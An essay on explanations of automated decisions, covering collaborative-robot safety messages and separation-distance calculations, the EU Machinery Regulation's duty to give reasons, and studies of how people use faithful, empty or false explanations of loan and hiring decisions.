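A safety controller's behaviour is the easiest to explain. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a controller whose laser scanner monitors a protective field around the robot and a wider warning field around that. The robot works at full speed while the warning field is clear, slows steadily as someone comes closer, and stops when they enter the protective field. The controller's log therefore contains the actual reason for each stop, just as a rule list contains the reason for a refused loan.

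The wording of the message can still introduce an error. A laser scanner measures distances and can't distinguish a leg from a trolley, so the faithful message is "object in the protective field", since "person" would be a guess. A stop can also have two causes, each sufficient on its own. If a gate is open while someone stands in the field, and the display shows only the field as the cause, the worker will step back and wait for a restart that doesn't come. The display should list every condition that is keeping the arm stopped.

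The explanation should also name the kind of stop, because a worker sees the same motionless arm after an emergency stop, a protective stop or a normal stop. The international standard for robot cells, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO 10218-2:2025), covers the three in separate clauses.

Task planners often use a behaviour tree, which *Towards Cognitive Collaborative Robots* (Oh, 2025) describes as a hierarchy of subtasks, each with its own conditions and expected outcomes. If a condition fails, the tree can switch to a fallback, such as waiting. The software runs the tree to select the robot's next step, so the active branch is the real reason for that step. A message taken from the tree can also include the robot's next movement, which matters to a worker who is about to put a bracket in the tray by hand. But the tree's conditions rely on sensor readings, which can be wrong. The message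 "Tray sensor reads empty" is still true if the sensor has failed, and a worker who can see a bracket in the tray will know to check the sensor.

A learned policy contains no explicit reasons for the robot's movements. Its log shows what the cameras recorded and how the arm moved, but someone has to work out how the two are connected. To do this, engineers can run the policy again on an altered image. For example, if the arm reached into the left bin, they can erase the bracket in that bin from the image and see whether the policy still sends the arm there. This gives good evidence about one movement, but usually too late to help the worker standing next to the robot.

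Another option is to train a simple, readable model to imitate the policy. Oh tried this on CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. The original network reached the maximum score, but its readable copy had a fidelity of 49%. CartPole allows two actions, pushing left or right, so if that figure is the share of matching choices, the copy matched the original about as often as random guessing would. Oh suggests that such partial copies could serve as inspection tools, but this one would give an inspector the wrong reason about half the time.

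Policies are becoming more general. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) surveys large models that can adapt to many tasks and robots. Some produce only a plan for other software to carry out, and a display can at least show the plan's sub-goals. Others output motor commands directly. The most advanced combine planning with control and may also explain failures in words. Kube and colleagues rated 324 of these models on 149 criteria for industrial use, using a language model that they validated against expert judgements. Even the best met only a fraction of the criteria, so most factory workers probably still deal with robots that follow rules and fixed programs.

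If a robot model generates written reasons before the robot moves, researchers can edit the text to test whether it affects the movement, as they did with driving models. For example, they could replace "the bracket is in the left bin" with "the bracket is in the right bin" and see whether the arm's movement changes to match. An arm is easier to test than a car because a laboratory can put every object back in place and repeat the real movement. Until a model has passed such a test, a display should show the planned movement but not the written reason.

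### Why the robot slowed down

The safety controller's main rule for shared workspaces requires the robot to be able to stop before a person can reach it. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. The robot must keep at least the protective separation distance, which has six terms:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) defines these terms. S_h is how far the person can walk before the robot has stopped, S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for a hand or arm that gets closer before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

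Suppose a robot arm is moving towards a worker at 1 metre per second. It starts to brake 0.1 seconds after the sensor detects her and needs another 0.3 seconds to stop. The controller uses an assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second towards the arm.

| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person's approach | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
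| Braking | 1.0 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 m |
| Margins (C, Z_d and Z_r together) | Set by the cell's designer | 0.20 m |
| Protective separation distance | | 1.09 m |

The robot therefore has to slow down when she is nearer than 1.09 metres. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 moved the distance formulas into its Annex L. The annex is normative, so a robot cell that relies on this method has to follow it to meet the standard. A draft of the new edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2021), had already listed the annex as normative.

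A slower robot needs less room, so the controller can often reduce its speed instead of stopping it. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses the rule in this direction and calculates the highest safe speed from the current distance. If the arm in the example always brakes equally hard, the required distance at speed v is

S_p = 0.36 + 0.58v + 0.15v²

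The arm may move towards the worker at up to 0.78 metres per second when she is 0.90 metres away. The limit is 0.5 metres per second at 0.69 metres, and the arm must stand still at 0.36 metres.

The worker needs little of this. A usable message at 0.90 metres would be "Slowed: object 0.9 m away, left side. Full speed when clear to 1.1 m." It gives the measurement that triggered the slowdown and the change that would end it, so it is also a counterfactual explanation. The explanation is exact because the controller applies a known formula. The six terms should go in the log, where a technician can check them.

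The message "Slowed because you are walking towards the robot" would be unfaithful, because the controller assumed a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and would have slowed the arm just as much if the worker had been standing still. That assumption accounts for more than half of the distance. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* used 0.8 metres per second because its workspace was small, and with that value the distance in this example would fall from 1.09 to 0.77 metres.

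The limit also changes with the robot's speed. If the arm moved at 1.5 metres per second in another part of the job, the limit would be 1.57 metres, and a worker who had learned to treat 1.1 metres as safe would be wrong. The display should therefore recalculate the limit for each movement.

A message about a complete stop also has to include what will make the robot restart. In the cell with the laser scanner, the robot speeds up again as the worker moves away, without anyone pressing a button. The message "Stopped: object within 0.4 m. Restarts by itself when clear" warns her that stepping back will start the arm moving, perhaps towards a colleague on the other side.

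### Diagnosing a robot that has failed

When a robot fails, someone usually has to find the cause and fix it. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested what people without training in robotics need to know to do this. They simulated a robot that carries items such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and made it fail for six reasons. Sometimes the object was hidden or too far away, which a viewer could see, and sometimes the robot's hardware or software was at fault.

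Seventy people recruited online watched animations of these failures. They named the cause and a remedy for six failures without help, then for twelve more with either one of four kinds of message or no message. The shortest message gave only the failed action, such as "Robot could not find the object." The other three added the last step the robot had completed, the cause of the failure (for example, that the object was hidden from view), or both.

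Das and colleagues measured how much each person improved between the two rounds. Messages that gave the circumstance improved diagnosis more than messages without it or no message at all, and they led to better remedies than no message. Messages that included the last completed step also helped more than no message. Messages with both additions worked best overall, especially for internal faults that people couldn't see in the animation.

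The short message is true but of little use, like a lender's statement that an applicant did not reach the minimum score. However, with 13 to 15 people in each group, the study could detect only large differences between messages.

The researchers had written these messages by hand, knowing the true cause of each failure. They then trained a neural network to generate the messages from data such as the robot's speed, its distance from the object and the status of each action. They trained it on the kitchen simulations and tested it in a new setting, an office, where an average of 82% of its messages matched the correct sentence exactly. Some of the others said that an object was too far away when the fault was in the controller. In a factory, that mistake could lead a worker to enter the robot's cell and move a part unnecessarily.

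In a second study, 41 people diagnosed the office failures about as well with the network's messages as with the handwritten ones. This result is less reassuring because Das and colleagues had trained ten versions of the network and chosen the one that did best on the same office simulations. They also averaged the results over correct and incorrect messages, so the study can't show how often a wrong message misled someone who would otherwise have found the fault.

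The study scored participants' diagnoses and remedies, but not how quickly they reached them or how much they trusted the robot. An experienced factory worker might gain less from the messages than someone who has never seen the machine, because she already knows its usual faults. But she has to read the display next to a real arm while the production line waits, and may not have time to study the scene from three angles as the participants could.

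*Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026), a survey of systems that adapt factory work to the worker, warns that people may accept a system's decisions blindly or reject them systematically. It recommends that a system continuously display its confidence and its limits, but adds that this is useless if the operator has no authority to act on that information. It also cites research in which workers judged humanoid robots more leniently, much as they would a human colleague. A robot's shape could therefore affect how readily a worker believes its explanation, whether or not the explanation is faithful.

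### From heart rate to bench height

Attributions such as SHAP values suit these messages poorly. Pereira and colleagues conclude that such attributions make sense to data scientists but are "rarely actionable for factory floor operators". Their example is a system that estimated fatigue in 43 manufacturing workers from wearable sensors. SHAP identified the rotation speed of a chest sensor and the maximum heart rate as the strongest predictors. A dashboard displayed the workers' physical signs and a continuous fatigue score, but it did not indicate what a worker or supervisor should do about a high score.

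The survey calls for explanations in the form of instructions, such as "lower the bench 85 cm to reduce overhead reaching". Such instructions are easier to act on, but they have to be worded precisely. This one presumably means lowering the bench to a height of 85 centimetres, since lowering it by 85 centimetres would put most benches close to the floor.

An instruction also implies more than the attribution supports. A high contribution from chest movement doesn't show that the worker was reaching overhead, or that a lower bench would reduce the fatigue estimate. A factory can test the bench's effect by lowering it for a few shifts and checking whether the estimate falls.

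Pereira and colleagues base their conclusion on published research and did not test it on operators. They propose studies that compare explanations for different roles, including operators, safety managers and occupational health staff. The sensor ranking might well help a maintenance engineer discover, for instance, that a loose chest strap had caused the high reading.

### "What it is going to do and why"

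From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, will require some robots to give reasons. It will apply in every member state without national legislation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note from EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, confirms that the AI omnibus of July 2026 did not postpone the regulation.

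Annex III, section 1.1.6, point (g) requires manufacturers, where relevant, to design certain machines so that each can "communicate its planned actions (such as what it is going to do and why)" in terms its operators can understand. The machine must also respond to people appropriately, for example through words or gestures. Workers get this explanation by default, without having to ask. Because the requirement includes the words "and why", a flashing light before each movement may not be enough.

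Point (g) covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A robot that continues to learn in the factory clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a robot whose training ended before delivery does. A safety controller with fixed limits would not qualify on its own. The duty to give reasons therefore applies mainly to robots whose reasons are hard to establish, and may not cover those that could just display a log entry.

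The requirement also applies only to planned actions. It would cover a message that the arm is about to move to the left bin because the right one is empty. It doesn't expressly cover the reason for a stop that has already happened, which participants in Das and colleagues' study had to work out.

The annex defines operators as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. Someone who only walks through the danger zone is an "exposed person". Other safety requirements protect exposed persons, but point (g) doesn't entitle them to an explanation.

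The regulation does not expressly require the stated reason to be the true one. Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, is meant to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress, and a plausible but false reason might do that quite well. Section 1.2.1 gives a worker a stronger argument, because it requires that reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation not lead to hazardous situations. If a display gives the wrong cause for a pause and a worker reaches into the cell because of it, the manufacturer would find it hard to argue that the mistake was unforeseeable.

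She would have difficulty proving what caused the pause. Section 1.2.1 also requires self-evolving machines to allow recording of data on their safety software's decisions, and the data must be kept for one year. But the section gives the worker no access to these records, which serve only to demonstrate compliance to a national authority that makes a reasoned request.

Under the European Union's AI omnibus, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect listed parts of the AI Act, including its technical requirements for high-risk systems. The list does not include Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision.

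Robots that manufacturers placed on the EU market before 20 January 2027 under the old Machinery Directive can remain on sale, so many workers will have to wait for newer machines. If the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet one of the annex's objectives, the manufacturer need only design the machine to come as close as possible. The maker of a robot with a learned policy could therefore display the planned movement and argue that nobody can yet supply a reliable reason for it. That argument will weaken if developers learn to tie a robot's movements to its stated decisions, as some have done with cars.

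## What affected people do with explanations

A lender can send a faithful explanation that the applicant doesn't read, misunderstands or can't use. Most experiments on how people use explanations involve people who work with an AI system and see many of its outputs. An applicant sees only one, but she knows facts about her own case that the system may have wrong, so the results may not apply to her. Many explanation methods have never been tested on people. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 21% of counterfactual methods had been tested on people.

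### Understanding a correct explanation

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether people understand a system better when its explanations are more faithful. They showed 200 people with university degrees jagged lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether a line contained a particular peak (Class A) or a particular valley (Class B), hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A coloured band marked the stretch that had supposedly decided the class. One group saw the band in exactly the right place, while the others saw it shifted so that it only partly overlapped the peak or valley. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

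| Overlap of the band with the real reason | Correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) | Participants who named the right pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference between 100% and 85% may be due to chance, but the fall at 70% is clear. Below that, people were already close to guessing, so their performance couldn't fall much further. Faithfulness therefore matters to readers, but it isn't enough. Even with a perfectly placed band, 31 of 51 people described a wrong pattern. The task was deliberately abstract, and a borrower who reads "credit utilization: 85%" has an easier job.

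Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their performance only in the group with perfect bands. A lender that asks applicants whether its letters are clear could therefore get good ratings for letters that give false reasons. People also tend to read too much into an explanation. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites work arguing that a simplified account of one decision can make people overestimate how well they understand the whole model.

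Legal training doesn't remove the difficulty. State and colleagues asked GDPR experts to judge explanations of loan refusals as if they were a bank's legal adviser. They approached about thirty experts, nine of whom completed the questionnaire, and held six interviews. Each participant saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual refusal: another SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals, and a pair of rules stating what had led to refusal and what would have led to approval.

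The experts found the chart of the whole model unclear and useless for contesting a decision. They were divided on the individual SHAP charts, although one said that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation", because they at least know where to ask. A small majority thought the counterfactuals were suitable for contesting a decision, and one pointed out that a customer could use them to check her data. But most didn't think counterfactuals let customers verify that the decision was lawful and fair. Several experts wanted plain text instead of charts.

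The participants' answers hardly differed between a correct refusal and one where the model had wrongly rated the applicant as high-risk. They were judging the explanations, not the refusals, so this doesn't show that they would miss an error. The study records the informed opinions of only nine people, but those opinions give a lender good reason not to paste the output of its explanation software into a letter.

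### Noticing that a decision is wrong

Explanations can make people less likely to catch a mistake. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,500 people in which those who got an explanation with each AI recommendation accepted more of the recommendations, including wrong ones. The evidence is mixed, though. Baer and colleagues also cite experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance and improved decisions.

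Some people don't read them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that, contrary to the researchers' assumption, participants in a study of decision support did not look at every explanation in detail.

The applicant for the $12,000 car loan is better placed than these participants to spot an error, because she knows her card has a limit of $10,000. She can use that knowledge only if the letter leads her to the figure in her file. Experiments that plant an error in people's own records and count how many find it seem to be rare, but researchers could adapt an existing design. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), participants applied for simulated loans, could try to improve their credit level, and earned a bonus that depended on the outcome. Flowcharts and text explained the model's decisions. Researchers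 could record the wrong credit level for some participants and compare how many noticed it after receiving a vague reason, a specific figure or no reason.

### Wanting reasons and asking for them

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers to make eight choices, each between two hiring systems whose features were randomly varied. The table shows how much each change in a feature raised the probability that a participant chose a system.

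| Change to the hiring system | Increase in probability |
| --- | --- |
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 points |
| A human decides with the AI's help, instead of the AI alone | 27.2 points |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 points |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

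Job seekers want explanations, but less than they want a person to make the decision. They valued explanations and appeals about as much when the system's error rate was 10% as when it was 30%. If they wanted them only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more at the higher rate. Wang and colleagues consider this result consistent with valuing fair procedure partly for its own sake, though they note that applicants may also doubt that appeals work in a system that errs so often. The choices were hypothetical, and participants saw only the words "meaningful explanation", so the study can't show what they would have done with an actual explanation.

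People who value explanations may still not ask for them. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) describes experiments by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers, deciding on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's predictions of default. According to Harvard's summary, how often they avoided explanations depended on their financial incentives. That difference almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the demographic information, so participants were probably avoiding evidence of discrimination they stood to profit from.

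A second experiment removed the conflict between fairness and profit. Chan concluded that people still demand too few explanations, because they don't foresee how an explanation will combine with what they already know. For example, an AI may rate a loan as high-risk because of a two-year gap in employment. Someone who knows the borrower spent those years finishing a degree can discount the warning, but only after learning that the gap was the reason for it.

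This is probably the best experimental argument for giving explanations by default. A refused applicant has more private knowledge about her case than anyone else, and if she underestimates its value as Chan's participants did, she won't reply to a notice that only offers reasons on request. But his participants were deciding about other people's loans, so someone still needs to test this on applicants.

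An explanation also has to contain grounds for a complaint. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that counterfactuals and LIME are of limited value for this. In their example, a loan applicant is refused because she lives in a neighbourhood where many people default. A counterfactual might show that she would have got the loan at another address. She can object to that, but the counterfactual gives her no evidence about whether her address is a fair basis for the decision.

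Even a general description of how an algorithm works can help the people it affects, as a case from Australia's welfare system shows. Vredenburgh's *The right to explanation* describes how the government used an algorithm to detect overpaid benefits by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year. If a seasonal worker earned $26,000 in six months and claimed benefits for the other six, when she earned nothing, the algorithm would assign her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight and she would get a debt notice. Once public campaigns had explained this method, people could correct such mistakes without an explanation of their own notice. Vredenburgh doesn't report how many did.

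### Trust in empty and false reasons

Some experiments give one group placebic explanations, which have the form of a reason but contain no information, such as "we refused your application because of our assessment". *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several of these experiments. In one, explanations made a recommender of healthy choices seem more trustworthy, but placebic explanations did so just as much. In another, placebic explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier.

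How people respond to an explanation can depend on its source. In one of the reviewed studies, empty explanations raised trust only when people thought a human had written them. In another, empty explanations made human moderators who removed posts seem less biased, but not AI moderators. A company might therefore gain more trust from an empty explanation if an employee signs it.

In the experiments reported in *Beyond Satisfaction*, people solving chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after getting explanations they could act on than after getting empty ones. Trust ratings alone would not reliably show that difference.

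People can also come to trust a system because of false reasons. *How do I fool you?* (2019) showed 41 domain experts either a model's actual workings or one of several explanations of it. The experts found the model untrustworthy, but two of the explanations led them to trust it. Their trust depended most on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. A lender that discriminates could therefore win trust just by naming harmless factors. Users in *Dice in the Black Box* (2018) came to trust an algorithm that responded at random, so people may not even need an explanation to trust a system.

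But explanations don't always raise trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that they lowered trust in a classifier that was right 97% of the time and had no effect on trust in one that was right 3% of the time. Participants could compare many of the classifier's answers with their own judgement. An applicant with one refusal has no such record, so she may be easier to mislead.

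A true explanation can also lower trust for good reason. According to the review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), people rated a system as less fair when explanations helped them see that it distributed benefits unevenly, and as fairer when explanations helped them see an equal distribution. A lender that judged its letters by how fair applicants thought it was would have an incentive to leave out information that revealed uneven treatment.

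This makes favourable ratings hard to interpret. In *Let's Get You Hired* (2025), a recruitment system explained its decisions, and job seekers rated it 40% fairer than conventional hiring. They were comparing it with their own past experience, and the reported correlations imply only about 20 participants. The study had no group that received empty explanations, so we can't tell whether participants valued the reasons or just liked getting an answer. Similarly, if a lender sends reasons to everyone by default, a false template will reassure everyone it misleads, including people who would never have asked for reasons.

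### Why is that the rule?

A refused applicant may understand which factor counted against her and still ask why it should count. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that explanations of how a model reached its output do not answer this question. People tend to see a decision system as acting on the intentions of the institution that uses it, so they want to know what the system is for and whether its use is right. Kolářová and Schmude call this information a justification.

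Advocates of justifications argue that they give people information they need and that technical explanations leave out. Justifications can also, they argue, help people decide whether to accept or contest a decision, and through which channel. They also argue that an institution that has to state its goals and values can be held to them, which encourages everyone involved in building the system to consider who is accountable.

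Kolářová and Schmude argue that a justification should describe the norms behind the system, present more than one point of view, invite challenge and suit the relationship between the institution and the person. Their example is a system for rating jobseekers' chances of finding work, which the Austrian employment agency planned to use until deployment stopped in 2020. One sheet for jobseekers gives arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm them. Another lists the ethical principles the agency had stated for the system. They suggest adding a sheet on whether the system meets these principles in practice.

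That addition seems essential. They expect justifications to make unfavourable decisions easier to accept. They cite a food-donation project in which people who had helped choose the system's priorities accepted decisions that favoured others. But a persuasive statement of values could also make people accept a wrong decision, as empty reasons do. They present an argument and two designs, but report no experiment testing whether justifications help people tell right decisions from wrong ones.

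Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, go further and conclude that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. This might be enough for someone deciding whether a bank should use the model. It would not help the car buyer, because a bank can have good reasons to consider credit utilization and still use the wrong figure for her. A standard letter could meet both needs by printing her figures and adding a sentence such as "We consider utilization because borrowers who use most of their credit have defaulted more often."

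### Is there a right to an explanation?

Philosophers disagree about whether people have a moral right to explanations from institutions. Vredenburgh holds that a right is justified if it protects an important and widely shared interest from a standing threat, if alternatives would protect that interest less well, and if its costs are tolerable. The interest here is informed self-advocacy, which requires that people can influence the rules that govern them, adjust their behaviour to those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Opaque systems threaten this interest, which matters most when people deal with institutions they can't realistically avoid, such as employers, lenders and welfare offices.

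Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations as well as evidence that something is wrong, and gives the example of Kyle Behm, who was turned down for a series of low-skilled jobs after personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would not have known that they had a case. They would need to be told why the employer considered the test relevant.

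Explanations detailed enough to be accurate may be too hard to understand, and tailoring them to each person may cost too much. Vredenburgh therefore proposes a modest right to explanation. Decision-makers would have to describe the relevant rules in general terms and give the main reasons for them, and people would have access to free expert help in using this information. The description may be only approximately true of a complex model.

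A general rule would have been enough for the Australian worker, but the car buyer also needs her own figures. Vredenburgh allows more personal explanations where the stakes are high, and contrasts two areas of US law. Credit law requires reasons for every refusal, while discrimination law requires an employer to justify its practice once there is evidence of unfairness. On this view, a lender should explain by default, but an employer might explain only when a suspicious pattern appears, because one job application usually matters less than one loan. This distinction is weaker if many employers use the same test, as Behm's case suggests.

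In a 2026 reply in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz accept that an explanation useful for self-advocacy must be reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (others can check it). But they argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria along the way. For example, editors hiring a newspaper's first data reporter may recognise a strength in someone's portfolio that they could not have listed beforehand. If they may rely only on reasons that a rejected candidate can check, they will come to favour degrees and years of experience, and hire worse reporters.

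Cordasco and Véliz see a similar trade-off in AI systems. They conclude that self-advocacy can't support a general right to full explanations, because such a right would systematically make decisions worse. Where people are owed full explanations, the grounds are legality, fairness and trust.

The argument is strongest for hiring and promotion. In consumer credit, the lender decides in advance to predict whether the borrower will repay, and readable models predict that almost as well as complex ones, so a default duty to explain reduces accuracy only slightly. For more open-ended decisions, an employer could by default report the facts it relied on and how to correct them, without claiming that a checklist captures its whole judgement. However, if empty explanations can also produce trust, then trust is a weak reason to require full ones.

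Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject most versions of the right as unnecessary, impossible to fulfil or a poor way to get people what they need. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare to support a right. A lender that explains decisions only on request will have trouble measuring how rare these cases are. Explaining decisions by default would at least produce the complaints needed to count them.

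A right to explanation can benefit some people more than others, even if everyone has it. In a talk announced by PhilTech Talks, Vredenburgh argues that the right seems "objectionably inegalitarian" in consumer credit because of its distributional consequences. If reasons are sent automatically, people who know they can ask no longer have an advantage, but those with time, money or a lawyer can still do more with the letter. The free experts are therefore an important part of the original proposal.

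### Are people held to a lower standard?

Critics object that a right to explanation holds machines to a standard that people don't meet. A loan officer can't report how her brain works, and the reasons she gives may be a rationalisation. Karlan and Kugelberg add that nobody has justified demanding more of automated decisions than of comparable policies based on social or natural science.

Vredenburgh answers that the right applies to human bureaucracies as well. Many laws already require people to give reasons. UK employment law requires employers to give reasons for a dismissal on request, and Regulation B requires loan officers to give reasons for their decisions. Where people ought to have this duty but don't, the better remedy may be to extend it to them.

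Vredenburgh also argues that requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for human decision-makers, because algorithms are easier to explain. A lender can rerun a stored model with a different utilization figure in a fraction of a second, but it can't recreate a loan officer's state of mind when she made a past decision. This makes many computed reasons testable, though not necessarily faithful.

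*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) recommends avoiding systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people only to check outputs. It favors using AI in roles where someone can still explain the decision, even if the supporting system is opaque. This works if the person actually makes the decision. If an employee approves a courier's suspension after twenty seconds, her explanation may be less faithful than the fraud model's log.

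The purpose of contesting decisions also affects how strict the standard for faithfulness should be. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, distinguish the value of contesting decisions as a way to correct errors from its value as a form of respect, and ask whether a plausible approximation could replace a faithful explanation. An approximation can't be relied on for correcting errors, since a plausible reason may send the applicant to the wrong part of her file. A person who learns that a lender or loan officer sent her an invented reason is also unlikely to feel respected, however courteous and clear the letter was.
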